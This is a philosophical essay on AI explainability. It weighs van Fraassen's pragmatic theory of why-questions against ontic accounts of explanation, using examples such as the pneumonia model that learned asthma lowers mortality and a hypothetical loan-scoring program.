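# Is Explainability a Human Construct? When Explanations of AI Systems Are True and When They Are Only Useful

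## What an AI explanation can be about

Explainability, in artificial intelligence, is the degree to which people can get an account of why an AI system produces its outputs. It is mostly a concern in machine learning, where engineers choose a general form for a program, supply examples, and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers (its weights) until its outputs fit the examples. The engineers do not write out the steps that the program follows. Neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple connected units, are the most prominent programs of this kind and among the hardest to explain. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining them, but they disagree about whether these methods reveal facts about the system or only produce something that a human audience finds satisfying.

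The field goes by two names, "explainable AI" and "interpretability", and authors disagree on how they differ. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses them interchangeably but notes that others use them for separate research agendas. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, by the philosopher Tim Räz (2024), treats explainable AI as part of interpretability. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) recommends "interpretability" as the better term. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for unifying the methods, separates interpretation, which is one person's own reading of some information, from explanation, which is communicated between people. None of these distinctions has become standard. It is simplest to treat the two terms as synonyms and to reserve "mechanistic interpretability" for one research programme within the field.

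### Why a network needs explaining when every number in it is known

Philosophers call what needs explaining the explanandum, and the facts offered to explain it the explanans. In Räz's example of a rock shattering a window, the shattering is the explanandum and the rock's impact is the explanans. Not every true statement about a thing explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species' appearance accurately without explaining anything a biologist wants to know about the species.

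A trained network raises the same difficulty in an extreme form. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers know every weight, can compute the output for any input, can repeat any experiment exactly and can alter any part of the network. Biologists have no comparable access to what they study. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that understanding "remains elusive", because training produced the procedure that the network follows and nobody designed it. Lillicrap and Kording make a similar point in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019). Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand those lines. After training, anyone can inspect a complete description of the network, but Lillicrap and Kording report that neither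 they nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how it works.

Neural networks are hard to explain partly because they are so large. AlexNet, an image classifier from the early 2010s, has over 60 million weights, according to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016), and current language models are far larger. So an explanation presumably has to be shorter than the network. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues that some description more compressed than a list of all weights and activity values ought to exist, though people won't necessarily find it satisfying. But a description needs to be more than short to explain a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that a zip file is a compressed version of the original data, and it isn't obvious that having one helps anyone understand the data better.

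### What researchers offer as explanations

Feature attributions are the most familiar kind of explanation. A feature is one part of the model's input, such as a patient's age or a pixel in an image, and an attribution method gives each feature a number for its share in one output. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes how methods compute that share differently. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one around a single input, SHAP estimates what each feature contributes when other features vary, and Integrated Gradients measures each feature's contribution relative to a chosen baseline input.

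Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look inside the network for the causal steps by which it computes its outputs. They can explain a piece of behaviour by proposing a circuit, a part of the network that they claim carries it out. They test the claim by disabling or altering that part and checking whether the output changes as they predicted.

Single units inside a network are a poor basis for such accounts, because one unit often responds to unrelated things. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees. To address this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to represent the first network's internal activity with only a few active units at a time. People then look at what activates each new unit and label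 it, for example "Golden Gate Bridge". Confusingly, researchers call these units features too.

Finally, a user can ask a language model why it gave an answer. The reply is more output from the same network. It can be plausible (people find it convincing) without being faithful (correctly describing how the model produced the answer).

### Behaviour, mechanism and the world

Each of these explanations has a target, which is the thing it is about. The target may be the model's behaviour (which outputs it gives for which inputs), the mechanism inside the model that produces this behaviour, or the phenomenon in the world that the model learned to predict. Räz makes a finer division that counts the data and the training procedure separately, and the data will matter below.

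An experiment reported in Nautilus shows how much the possible targets of an explanation can differ. Abhishek Das, Dhruv Batra and their colleagues built a network that answered questions about photographs and took in only a small patch of the picture at a time, so that the researchers could track its focus. One question was whether a window had drapes. The network answered such questions about as accurately as the best humans, which is a fact about its behaviour. But it focused on the bottom of the picture rather than searching for a window, and it stopped searching if there was a bed there. This suggests that its mechanism relied on beds. In the training photographs, windows with drapes tended to be in bedrooms, and Batra says that the machines pick up such "facts about the dataset". None of this explains why any actual room has drapes.

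A model's good behaviour, then, does not reveal its mechanism. Williams and colleagues explain that, in general, many different algorithms can perform the same task. They also warn against ignoring behaviour, since the pattern of a model's errors can rule out some candidate mechanisms.

The step from mechanism to world has a difficulty of its own, which Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary researcher, Laura, and real data on students in Portugal. Laura first predicts mathematics grades, on a scale from 0 to 20, with a one-line equation:

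predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − average Portuguese grade)

Each number in the equation has a meaning outside the model. A student with an average grade in Portuguese gets a predicted mathematics grade of 10.46, and each extra point in Portuguese is associated with another 0.77 points in mathematics. If the equation fits reasonably well, we can learn something about the students by reading it. Laura then trains a three-layer neural network on all the attributes in the data. Its mean squared error on students outside the training data is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the equation. But no single weight in the network corresponds to anything about students. A high weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the other weights. Auditing the network is therefore a separate task from learning about students, and Freiesleben and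 colleagues complain that interpretability research often conflates the two.

### The model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of death

A medical case shows what can go wrong when people treat them as the same thing. In the mid-1990s, a US research project set out to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyses one of its datasets, which held 14,199 adult patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. The records came from 78 hospitals in 23 states and covered inpatients discharged between July 1987 and December 1988 (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*). Clinical experts picked 46 variables, from age and medical history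 to blood tests and chest X-rays.

The project tried several kinds of model, including a program that learned if–then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives a typical rule, which predicts high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60. From one of the pneumonia datasets, the program also learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients, although doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that a smaller share of them died than in the general population.

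Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, though they only slightly outperformed logistic regression (a standard statistical model with one readable weight per variable) on the dataset in the 2015 paper. The team decided not to use the networks on patients because, if the rule program had learned the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too, and nobody could tell what else they had learned. Logistic regression had also learned the pattern, but a person could find its weight for asthma and change it.

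For the 2015 analysis, Caruana and colleagues used a model that adds up separate risk scores, one for each of the 46 variables and ten more for pairs of variables. It performed slightly better than the models they compared it with. Its AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons, and the researchers in the 1990s project had not noticed either effect. This explanation of the model involves no guesswork, because the asthma score is one of the numbers the model adds up. An expert can set that score to zero or redraw it.

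The statement "asthma lowers the risk of death" was true of the model, which predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and of the hospital records, in which those patients died less often. As advice on whom to send home, it was false and dangerous. Basing that advice on the records required an assumption that Cooper and colleagues state openly, that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. They could not check this assumption, which fails for asthma, because the database contained only inpatients and a trial that sent severely ill people home at random would have been unethical.

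Whether the learned pattern is an error therefore depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, notes that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care *should* count asthma as lowering the risk. The same model misleads a doctor deciding whom to admit.

The intensive-care story is also an explanation, but it explains the world, and it has weaker support than the explanation of the model. None of the 46 variables records what treatment a patient received. Caruana later reported that doctors said patients with asthma probably went straight into hospital, possibly into intensive care, and probably also sought help sooner because they watch their breathing. Nautilus describes this as a hospital policy, which neither of Caruana's accounts supports. The story is very likely right in outline, but it came from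 medical knowledge, not from the model. Caruana and colleagues write that their models "accurately explain the predictions they make" but are still based on correlation.

### Three claims about human construction

People who call explanation a human construct may mean several things. The weak claim is that people choose the question and the level of detail. Williams and colleagues give an example from biology. A researcher can treat a neuron's firing as a single step in a larger process, or can ask how ion channels in the cell produce it. Which level matters most depends largely on the researcher's goal.

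The middle claim is that nothing is an explanation unless someone could understand it. Mattioli and colleagues allow that a printout of every weight in a network, together with all its training data, might be a complete explanation of the model's decisions, though no human could take it in. Under the middle claim, it is not an explanation at all. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on how to specify requirements for self-explaining systems, defines an explanation even more strictly, as information that helps a representative of some target group understand the explanandum.

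The strong claim is that human interests or practices also settle what explains what. Suppose a patient with asthma survives pneumonia. A doctor explains the survival by citing the intensive care, while an insurer's statistician, who only needs to forecast deaths, cites the history of asthma. On the strong claim, each answer explains the survival relative to one practice of asking and answering, and no further fact could make either of them wrong about what *really* explains it. Someone who accepts only the weak claim would say that the doctor and the statistician asked different questions, and that the facts fix the right answer to each. One philosophical source for the strong claim is the work of Bas van Fraassen. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, he holds that a why-question itself determines how an answer must be related to the event.

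An argument for one of these claims does not establish the others. Räz accepts the weak claim without the strong one, agreeing that explanations depend to some extent on context and audience but rejecting the idea that they are independent of the facts. Someone could also accept the weak claim and deny the middle one, by holding that people choose the question but that a true answer can explain even if it is too long for anyone to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi come close to holding the middle claim without the strong one. They call explanations vehicles for understanding, but they test whether an explanation fits a network by checking whether the steps it describes match the network's activations, layer by layer, and that test does not depend on the audience. The strong claim does not imply the middle one either, since a community could adopt a practice of accepting computer-generated derivations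 as explanations even if none of its members, and perhaps no human, could understand them.

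## The case that explanation depends on who asks

The best-developed argument that explanation depends on who asks is in Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980), a defence of empiricism about science. In the chapter *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, van Fraassen holds that accepting a theory requires believing only that it fits everything people can observe, not that its claims about unobservable things are true. Explanation was a problem for this view, because if scientists want explanations, and explanations have to reveal hidden causes, then a theory that merely fits the observations leaves something out. Van Fraassen replied that whatever an explanation adds to a description comes from the situation of the person asking. Philosophers call such an account pragmatic, borrowing the linguists' word for whatever in language depends on speaker and audience.

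### The three parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, compares being an explanation with being a son. Every son is a man, but he is a son only in relation to a parent. Likewise, an explanation is ordinary information that counts as an explanation only in relation to a question it answers.

The question has three parts. Its topic is a statement that the asker takes to be true, for instance that a conductor in a power station warped. Its contrast class is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The asker may wonder why this conductor warped and the one beside it didn't, or why it warped instead of keeping its shape. Its relevance relation is the kind of reason the asker wants. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want to hear that the heart pumps it, or that it carries oxygen to the tissues. Van Fraassen writes the whole question as

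Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

where P is the topic, X the contrast class and R the relevance relation. An answer takes the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". For the answer to be true, P and A must be true and everything else in X false. A must also stand in the relation R to P and X, and that is all the word "because" conveys. According to van Fraassen, it tells the listener that A is the sort of reason the question called for. It doesn't name any further tie between A and P.

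The contrast matters because a good answer to one question can be useless for another that uses the same words. Van Fraassen illustrates this with paresis, a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in few of them. If a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis and his brothers don't, his untreated syphilis is a good answer. If somebody asks why he has it and the other members of his country club don't, when they all have a history of untreated syphilis too, doctors have no answer.

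Context also supplies the background knowledge people use to judge an answer. They can ask how probable A is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. Van Fraassen describes a university that admitted a smaller share of women than of men because more women applied to departments with low admission rates. Suppose it rejected Janet, who applied in history. Her sex seems to explain the rejection until we learn which department she chose. After that, knowing her sex doesn't change our estimate of her chances. Van Fraassen offers no formula for weighing these considerations, and admits he is less confident in this part of the theory than in the rest.

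### The tower and the shadow

The relevance relation does its main work on an old puzzle. A flagpole 100 feet high casts a shadow 75 feet long. If α is the angle of the sun above the horizon, then

shadow = height ÷ tan α, and height = shadow × tan α

so anyone who knows α and one length can calculate the other. Yet most people say that the height explains the shadow and deny that the shadow explains the height. A common diagnosis is that the pole causes the shadow. Van Fraassen's is that people who ask about flagpoles usually want one kind of reason. If that is right, a change of context should sometimes reverse the direction of explanation, and van Fraassen calls this a "crucial test" of the account.

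A short story supplies the context. The narrator, staying with an elderly Chevalier in France, complains at tea that the shadow of a tower is creeping over the terrace. The Chevalier says that he built the tower in 1930 on the spot where an ancestor greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 that year. The tower's height and the sun's position determine the length of the shadow. That night a housemaid tells the narrator that the Chevalier had killed a maid he loved, that the tower marks the place, and that he had vowed its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love at every sunset. On her account, the tower is that high because its shadow must reach the terrace.

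*The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) reports the philosopher Philip Kitcher's objection that the shadow still explains nothing here, and that the Chevalier's *intention* for the shadow to reach the terrace explains the height. This seems right, because if he had miscalculated and the shadow had fallen ten feet short, the length he intended would still explain the height, rather than the actual length. Cani concedes that van Fraassen did not solve the puzzle as earlier philosophers had posed it, but credits him with reinterpreting it.

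Another weakness of the story as a test is that it changes the facts along with the context. The Chevalier and the housemaid disagree about why he built the tower, and at most one of them is telling the truth. The story shows that people who ask about a tower's height can reasonably want to know its purpose, but not that a change of interest can turn an effect into the explanation of its own cause.

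### Why explanatory power is no evidence of truth

Scientific realists, who think that successful theories are true of unobservable things as well as observable ones, often count a theory's power to explain as evidence for it, beyond its fit with observation. Van Fraassen's theory of questions is partly meant to block this argument. If explanation relates a theory, a fact and a context, then praising a theory for explaining more than its rival is partly reporting which questions people want answered, and their interest in a question is no reason to believe a theory that answers it. The rest of an explanation is descriptive information, and scientists already have whatever evidence supports the description, so explanatory success adds no further evidence for the theory.

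Van Fraassen argues that a theory can explain a fact without being true, since people still say that Newton's theory explained the tides even though the theory is incorrect. Newton also declined to give a cause for gravity, and his theory was acceptable without one, though it would not have been if it were inconsistent. Van Fraassen still thinks the search for explanations is worthwhile because it tends to lead to simpler and more unified theories that are more likely to fit the observations.

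The argument works only if an explanation consists solely of description and the asker's interests. A realist will say that the relevance relation sometimes picks out real causes, and that one theory can be right about those causes and another wrong even when both fit the same observations. This dispute matters most for things like atoms and less for neural networks, because engineers can read a network's weights and activity directly. But even for a network, an explanation is not more likely to be faithful just because it answers a user's question well.

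### A refused loan

Van Fraassen's case for dependence on context comes down to two premises and a conclusion.

1. An explanation is an answer to a why-question.
2. Context fixes the contrast class and the relevance relation of a why-question. Neither the event nor the accepted science does.
3. So whether A explains B depends on context.

Suppose a bank's program takes an applicant's annual income in thousands of pounds, subtracts 20 for every payment missed in the past year, and approves a loan if the result is 30 or more. Ana earns £40,000 and missed one payment, so she scores 20 and the program refuses her. Last year she had the same income and no missed payments, so she scored 40 and got a loan. Ben earns £55,000 and also missed one payment, but he scores 35 and gets a loan.

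Suppose a bank's program refuses Ana a loan this year, though it approved her last year. If someone asks why it refused her this year but not last year, the answer is that she missed a payment, since her income didn't change. If someone asks why it refused Ana but approved Ben, the answer is that her income is lower, since Ben missed a payment too. The program and the refusal are the same in both questions, so "the missed payment explains the refusal" is neither true nor false until somebody supplies a contrast. The relevance relation, meaning the kind of information that counts as an answer, can also vary. An engineer who asks about this year and last year wants the step in the calculation that changed, while a regulator who asks the same question may want the bank's justification, perhaps that borrowers who miss payments default more often.

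The argument is good, but its conclusion is easy to overstate. Van Fraassen is right that nobody is "older, or a neighbour, except in relation to others", yet whether Ana is older than Ben is still a matter of fact. Likewise, once somebody has asked about the difference between Ana and Ben, nobody's interests determine whether the missed payment is that difference. The premises support only a somewhat broader version of the weak claim, in which people choose the contrast and the kind of reason as well as the question and the level of detail. The strong claim adds that human interests or practices also settle which answers are right.

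Van Fraassen has a further argument that might seem to close this gap. Saying that the missed payment made the difference means that Ana would have got her loan without it, and the truth of such conditionals depends on what the speaker silently holds fixed. One person, thinking of a fuse that leads to a barrel of gunpowder, says that if Tom lit it there would be an explosion. Another, thinking of how cautious Tom is, says there wouldn't, because he would disconnect the fuse first. They don't contradict each other. Similarly, if Ana had paid on time because she had taken a second job, her income would have been different too.

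But van Fraassen makes an exception for conditionals that follow strictly from a theory and the stated supposition. These have the same truth value in every context. He sets them aside as useless for the explanations he has in mind, and they probably are useless for explaining fuses and dying plants. But they are easy to find for computer programs. Under the bank's rule, for example, an applicant with an income of £40,000 and no missed payments gets a score of 40, whoever asks.

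### Can anything explain anything?

Whether the account supports the strong claim depends on what limits the relevance relation. Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, argued that nothing does. Cani gives Kitcher's formal version. For any two true statements, A and B, we can choose a contrast class that contains only B and its denial, and define the relevance relation as one that only A bears to B in that contrast. A is then the only answer to "Why B?". If A is the statement that Lisbon lies on the Tagus and B is the statement that the program refused Ana, then on this account Lisbon's position explains the refusal.

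In a less artificial example from Kitcher and Salmon, someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on another day of that year, and wants an answer in terms of astral influence. A true description of the stars and planets would then seem to explain his death. They concluded that van Fraassen has to limit what counts as relevant, or almost anything can explain almost anything. But if he sets limits, he has to admit that theories can have an objective merit besides fitting the phenomena, which he set out to deny.

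In *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (*Midwest Studies in Philosophy*, 1993), Lloyd and Anderson drew on earlier work by Alan Richardson to reply that van Fraassen does set a limit: "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Accepted science sets the range of possible factors, and the asker's interests determine which of them are relevant. Present science does not include astral influence, so a scientist should reject the question about Kennedy instead of answering it. Lloyd and Anderson also noted that Kitcher and Salmon themselves rejected it because twentieth-century science doesn't recognise astral influence, which is a fact about context that a pragmatist would also cite.

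The reply works as a defence against triviality, although it relies on van Fraassen's informal remarks, since his formal definition puts no condition on R. But it also means that the asker no longer sets the limit on relevance, and van Fraassen's wording leaves unclear what does. He writes that explanatory factors come from those which "are (or which the scientific theory lists as) objectively relevant". If the factors must actually be relevant, the limit depends on the facts. If a theory only has to list them as relevant, the limit depends on the people who accept the theory, and something like the strong claim survives at the level of whole communities. Cani accepts this consequence, and sees no problem with astrological explanations for people whose accepted knowledge includes astrology.

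The bank example lets us compare the two readings. Suppose all the staff believe that the program penalises certain postcodes, though in fact it never reads them. Relative to the staff's theory, Ana's postcode explains why she was refused. If somebody then looks at the code, the staff will say that they had been wrong about the postcode all along, not that it used to explain refusals. Lloyd and Anderson are right that people can consult only their best current theories, but that is a fact about how people find out what is relevant, and people who revise a theory think they are correcting a mistake.

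The weak claim therefore stands. The middle claim, that nothing is an explanation unless someone could understand it, gets little support because van Fraassen's definition of an answer doesn't require the asker to be able to understand it. The strong claim needs an argument from outside the pragmatic account, as several of the account's own defenders agree. Lloyd and Anderson think that realists and empiricists can describe the practice of explaining equally well, and should argue about objectivity directly. Cani cites Ernest Rutherford, who described the structure of the atom to explain how atoms scatter alpha particles. His explanation succeeded partly because physicists already expected answers of that kind, but it may still be a true description of atoms.

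### How the idea entered AI research

In AI, the idea spread mainly through the social sciences. In 2017 the computer scientist Tim Miller and two colleagues complained that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves and neglecting the people who would use them, a situation they called "inmates running the asylum". Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) then reviewed what social scientists had learned about how people explain things to each other. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, credit this work with reshaping the field and think its most influential finding was that people prefer contrastive explanations, which say why one thing happened rather than another. This preference is a good reason to tell Ana how her case differs from Ben's, but people could have it even if explanations existed independently of any question.

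Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, went further and proposed that the field should aim for understanding instead of explanation. Philosophers of science have traditionally required an explanation to be true. Páez thinks nobody can meet this requirement for an opaque neural network, because even someone with all the weights and training data could not trace a decision to particular causal paths inside it. The standard for understanding is less strict. A subway map, for example, helps passengers understand the network better by distorting distances and the positions of tunnels. A simple model that approximates a complicated one might help in the same way, provided it is as faithful as possible and its makers are open about its limits.

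Despite his paper's title, Páez rejects van Fraassen's theory, which he says lacks any objectivity. The "turn" in the title is towards the needs of users. A doctor or parole officer who relies on a model will never become a computer scientist, and needs an explanation suited to what they already know. That is reasonable, but the argument for giving up on truth is weaker. Researchers may be unable to trace a decision through a network only because they lack the tools, so their failure doesn't show that there is no true account to find.

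Páez also corrects a common confusion in the field between contrastive explanations and counterfactual statements. The contrastive explanation "Ana earns less than Ben" gives the reason the program refused her and not him, while the counterfactual "Ana would have got the loan if she had earned £50,000" describes what would have changed the outcome. The counterfactual answers a different question, though it is probably more useful to Ana.

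Sokol and Flach's definition of explainability includes the audience. They call it "insights that lead to understanding", and add that someone has to reason about these insights in light of what the recipient already knows. Their example is the decision tree, a chart of successive questions that lead to a prediction. A small tree explains its predictions to a reader who knows how to follow the branches. A very large tree is just as open to inspection, but most readers can no longer reason about it, so it doesn't explain its predictions to them. Even a small tree can mislead, and Sokol and Flach cite a study in which people without technical training assumed that the question at the top of the tree concerned the most important feature.

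This is the middle claim, adopted as a definition. It is practical, because a developer can test whether people understand something by questioning them, as a teacher does. But it means that a decision tree can stop being explainable when its reader changes, even though it still makes predictions in the same way. The definition describes successful communication, and Sokol and Flach seem aware that this alone is not enough, because they separately warn that some methods produce explanations that aren't true of the underlying model.

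*Explanation for Whom?* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, is closer to van Fraassen. It starts with a developer and a regulator who disagree about whether the same plot of feature attributions explains anything. Researchers usually judge such a plot by its faithfulness, stability and sparsity (how few features it uses). These properties describe how the plot relates to the model, but they are little help in judging whether it answers the question somebody wanted to ask. The paper recommends what it calls hospitality, which means that a record of a decision should give a labelled answer to each of several legitimate questions and show where the answers differ. For Ana, such a record would include both the comparison with last year and the comparison with Ben. This lets explanations vary with the question without making the facts relative, because all the answers have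 to come from the same decision.

### Do explanations emerge from the act of explaining?

The strong claim has its most determined recent defenders in Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026), in *Emergent, not Immanent*. They attribute three assumptions to mainstream research on explainable AI, and reject all of them:

- what needs explaining exists within the model
- at least some of it is there for researchers to discover
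- the tools and the person doing the explaining have a negligible effect on it

In place of these they adopt the "agential realism" of the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad, who drew on Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum experiments. When physicists send single particles towards two slits, an interference pattern appears or disappears depending on whether they measure which slit each particle goes through. Barad concluded that the observer, the apparatus and the thing observed do not exist as separate items before the measurement. Morreale and colleagues apply this to AI. An interpretation is not in the model waiting for someone to extract it. It emerges from the model, the people, the tools and the context together. They express this with a formula,

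δᵢ = D(M, Aᵢ, Hᵢ, Cᵢ)

in which M is the model, A the apparatus, H the human, C the context, and δ is what one particular arrangement of them yields. A person reads the results of several arrangements against each other, arrives at an explanation, and changes in the process.

In probing, researchers train a small program to detect, say, parts of speech in a network's internal activity. If it succeeds, they often conclude that the network stores grammatical knowledge. But the researchers chose the category "noun" themselves, and other categories might also have fitted. Integrated Gradients requires the researcher to choose a baseline input. A different baseline can give different numbers, so the numbers depend on that choice as well as on the network. Morreale and colleagues also examine a published study in which researchers grouped several of a language model's internal features under the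 label "Michael Jordan". Some of these features responded more strongly to Indiana Jones, Michael Jackson or air conditioners than to the basketball player.

The last example counts against the label, but it doesn't support the strong claim. The label is bad because it misdescribes what the features respond to, and anyone who runs the same inputs through the same network will get the same responses. If nothing about the features were independent of the people interpreting them, the label couldn't be wrong. The quantum analogy has a similar problem, because measuring which slit a particle goes through changes the pattern on the screen, whereas recording a network's activity doesn't change its outputs. Researchers do change a network when they disable part of it, but they can restore the original and repeat the experiment exactly.

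Morreale and colleagues could answer that they mean something broader, namely that the tools help determine what counts as a phenomenon. That is plausible, but it amounts to the weak claim, which van Fraassen's relevance relation already provides. Their own formula also suggests the weak claim. The apparatus, the human and the context each carry an index because they vary between arrangements, but the model M does not. The model stays the same throughout and constrains what each arrangement can yield.

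The same tension appears when they say that an explanation gains credibility if different methods repeatedly converge on it. Convergence is good evidence when the methods are responding to a common object, although it can also come from shared assumptions, which makes it weaker evidence. But if each method creates its own explanation, it's hard to see why convergence should count for anything.

The paper describes an imaginary case rather than a real use of its approach. A developer wants to know what a music-generating model has learned about the concept "sacred". The developer changes the prompt, leaves out recordings from a particular region, and compares notes with other listeners. It might turn out that organs and choirs accompany the word only when the training catalogue includes that region's music. Listeners' traditions help determine what sounds sacred, and inspecting the weights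 could not settle that. But whether the organs disappear when the recordings are removed depends on the model and its data, even if no one is listening. On the paper's evidence, the strong claim holds for some of the labels people give to a model's behavior, but not for how its outputs depend on its data.

The paper also contains two arguments that don't rest on Barad and need separate treatment. The first is that one method can yield several incompatible explanations, and the second is that machines may use concepts that people cannot grasp.

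### Does the asker have to be human?

The triple ⟨P, X, R⟩ includes no reference to people. Van Fraassen argues that even an omniscient being would not possess the complete explanation of everything. If it has no particular interests and never thinks of Caesar's death *as* a stabbing or *as* an assassination, no why-questions arise for it, and it has a great deal of information but no explanations. If it does have interests, its questions depend on context as much as ours do. An asker therefore needs interests and a habit of abstraction, but neither is unique to humans.

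AI researchers have been casual about whether the audience for an explanation must be human. Sokol and Flach say that an explanation is for "either a human or machine", and that another algorithm might need explanations with different properties. *In Terms of Explainability* defines explainability as the ability to describe a system to other systems or to humans, though it also ties the term to human understanding. If a machine can be the audience, even the middle claim no longer ties explanation to people. A printout of every weight in a network might be a good explanation for another program.

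A machine could also ask for an explanation. For example, software engineers can write a program that searches for the change that broke a test. Its topic is that the test fails today, its contrast is that the test passed yesterday, and it accepts only code changes as reasons. It can find the answer without an engineer present. One may object that the engineers chose the contrast and that the program doesn't want to know anything. This objection has some force against a simple search program, because van Fraassen describes explanation as a way to satisfy desires. It would have less force against a system that chose its own contrasts in pursuit of a goal.

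The pragmatic argument makes explanation relative to an asker. The asker need not be human, although nearly all askers so far have been. Defenders of the ontic account, who hold that explanations are causes and mechanisms in the world, deny that an explanation needs an asker.

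## The case that explanations exist without an audience

In 1984 the philosopher Wesley Salmon divided theories of explanation into three conceptions: epistemic, modal and ontic. On the epistemic conception, we explain an event by showing that someone who knew the laws of nature and the earlier conditions should have expected it. On the modal conception, we explain it by showing that it had to happen, and on the ontic conception, which Salmon favoured, by showing how it fits into the world's pattern of causes.

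The epistemic, modal and ontic conceptions hardly differ for an eclipse, because the same orbits cause it, make it unavoidable and let astronomers predict it. They differ more for events that happen by chance. An atom of carbon-14 has about a 1 in 8,300 chance of decaying in any given year. If one decays this year, nobody should have expected it and it didn't have to happen, so it is hard to explain on the epistemic and modal conceptions. On the ontic conception, the decay can still be explained by what produced it, an unstable nucleus with that chance of decaying.

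Unless its makers add a random choice at the end, as they do in most chatbots, a trained network is like an eclipse: the weights and the input cause the output, guarantee it, and let anyone with a computer deduce it. Because all three hold together, the dispute that matters for AI is a later one, about what kind of thing an explanation is. Wright and van Eck (2018), in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, describe how the terms have shifted. Salmon identified the epistemic conception mainly with arguments from laws. Its defenders now hold, more broadly, that explanations are representations, such as descriptions or models, that aim to increase knowledge. Defenders of the ontic account hold that explanations are the things represented.

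### Mechanisms that explain before anyone describes them

Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, stated the ontic account bluntly in a 2007 book. Craver wrote that explanations in this sense "are facts, not representations", and that they are neither right nor wrong. When a neuron fires, channels in its membrane let sodium and potassium through, which produces an electrical pulse. On Craver's view, the channels explain the pulse, and they did so before anyone knew the channels existed.

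In *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, Craver (2014) holds that a theory of explanation must distinguish explaining from other scientific achievements, such as predicting, measuring and classifying, and must provide a way to tell when a proposed explanation fails. He thinks nobody can do either by studying only the form of a representation. In the bank example, "Ana's missed payment lowered her score" and "Ana's postcode lowered her score" have the same form, and staff could derive either from a general rule, but only the first is true of the program. Craver concludes that a representation conveys explanatory information if and only if it describes the ontic explanation.

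This argument is convincing about failure, but it doesn't follow that the mechanism is itself an explanation. The mechanism can determine whether an explanation is accurate without being one, just as a coastline determines whether a map is accurate without being a map.

### Wright and van Eck's objections

Wright and van Eck attack this gap. As they reconstruct it, the main argument for the ontic account starts from the fact that "explanation" can mean either a text or the thing the text is about. They reply that this ambiguity alone doesn't make the second meaning legitimate, and they test that meaning on a case from the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben. Suppose a hurricane explains a loss of life and is the event that *The Times* reported on Tuesday. If explanations are things, then the event that *The Times* reported on Tuesday explains the loss of life. Wright and van Eck think this isn't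 literally true. If they are right, whether something explains depends on how people describe it, so the explanation can't simply be the event.

Sheredos (2019), in *Re-re-reconciling the epistemic and ontic views of explanation*, replies that a defender of the ontic account can accept the conclusion. The event killed people, and the newspaper report doesn't change that. This reply seems right. If I learn that a line of code written on a Friday lowered Ana's score, I have learned something true but nearly useless, and it would be strange to call it false because it didn't help me.

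A more serious objection is that the ontic account can't handle general explanations. Its standard examples are single events that cause other single events, but scientists mostly want to explain kinds of event, such as why neurons of some type typically fire as they do, and a kind can't cause anything. Wright and van Eck conclude that no explanation can be both a thing in the world and of real scientific interest. Sheredos agrees with the objection but thinks the account works for single cases, such as one firing of one neuron, and that scientists have real work to do on such cases.

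Neural networks don't fit neatly into either category. A network uses the same weights to produce all its outputs, so an explanation of how it handles thousands of inputs can still be about one particular object. But an explanation of how a certain type of network solves a task is general in the troublesome sense, because each network of that type has different weights.

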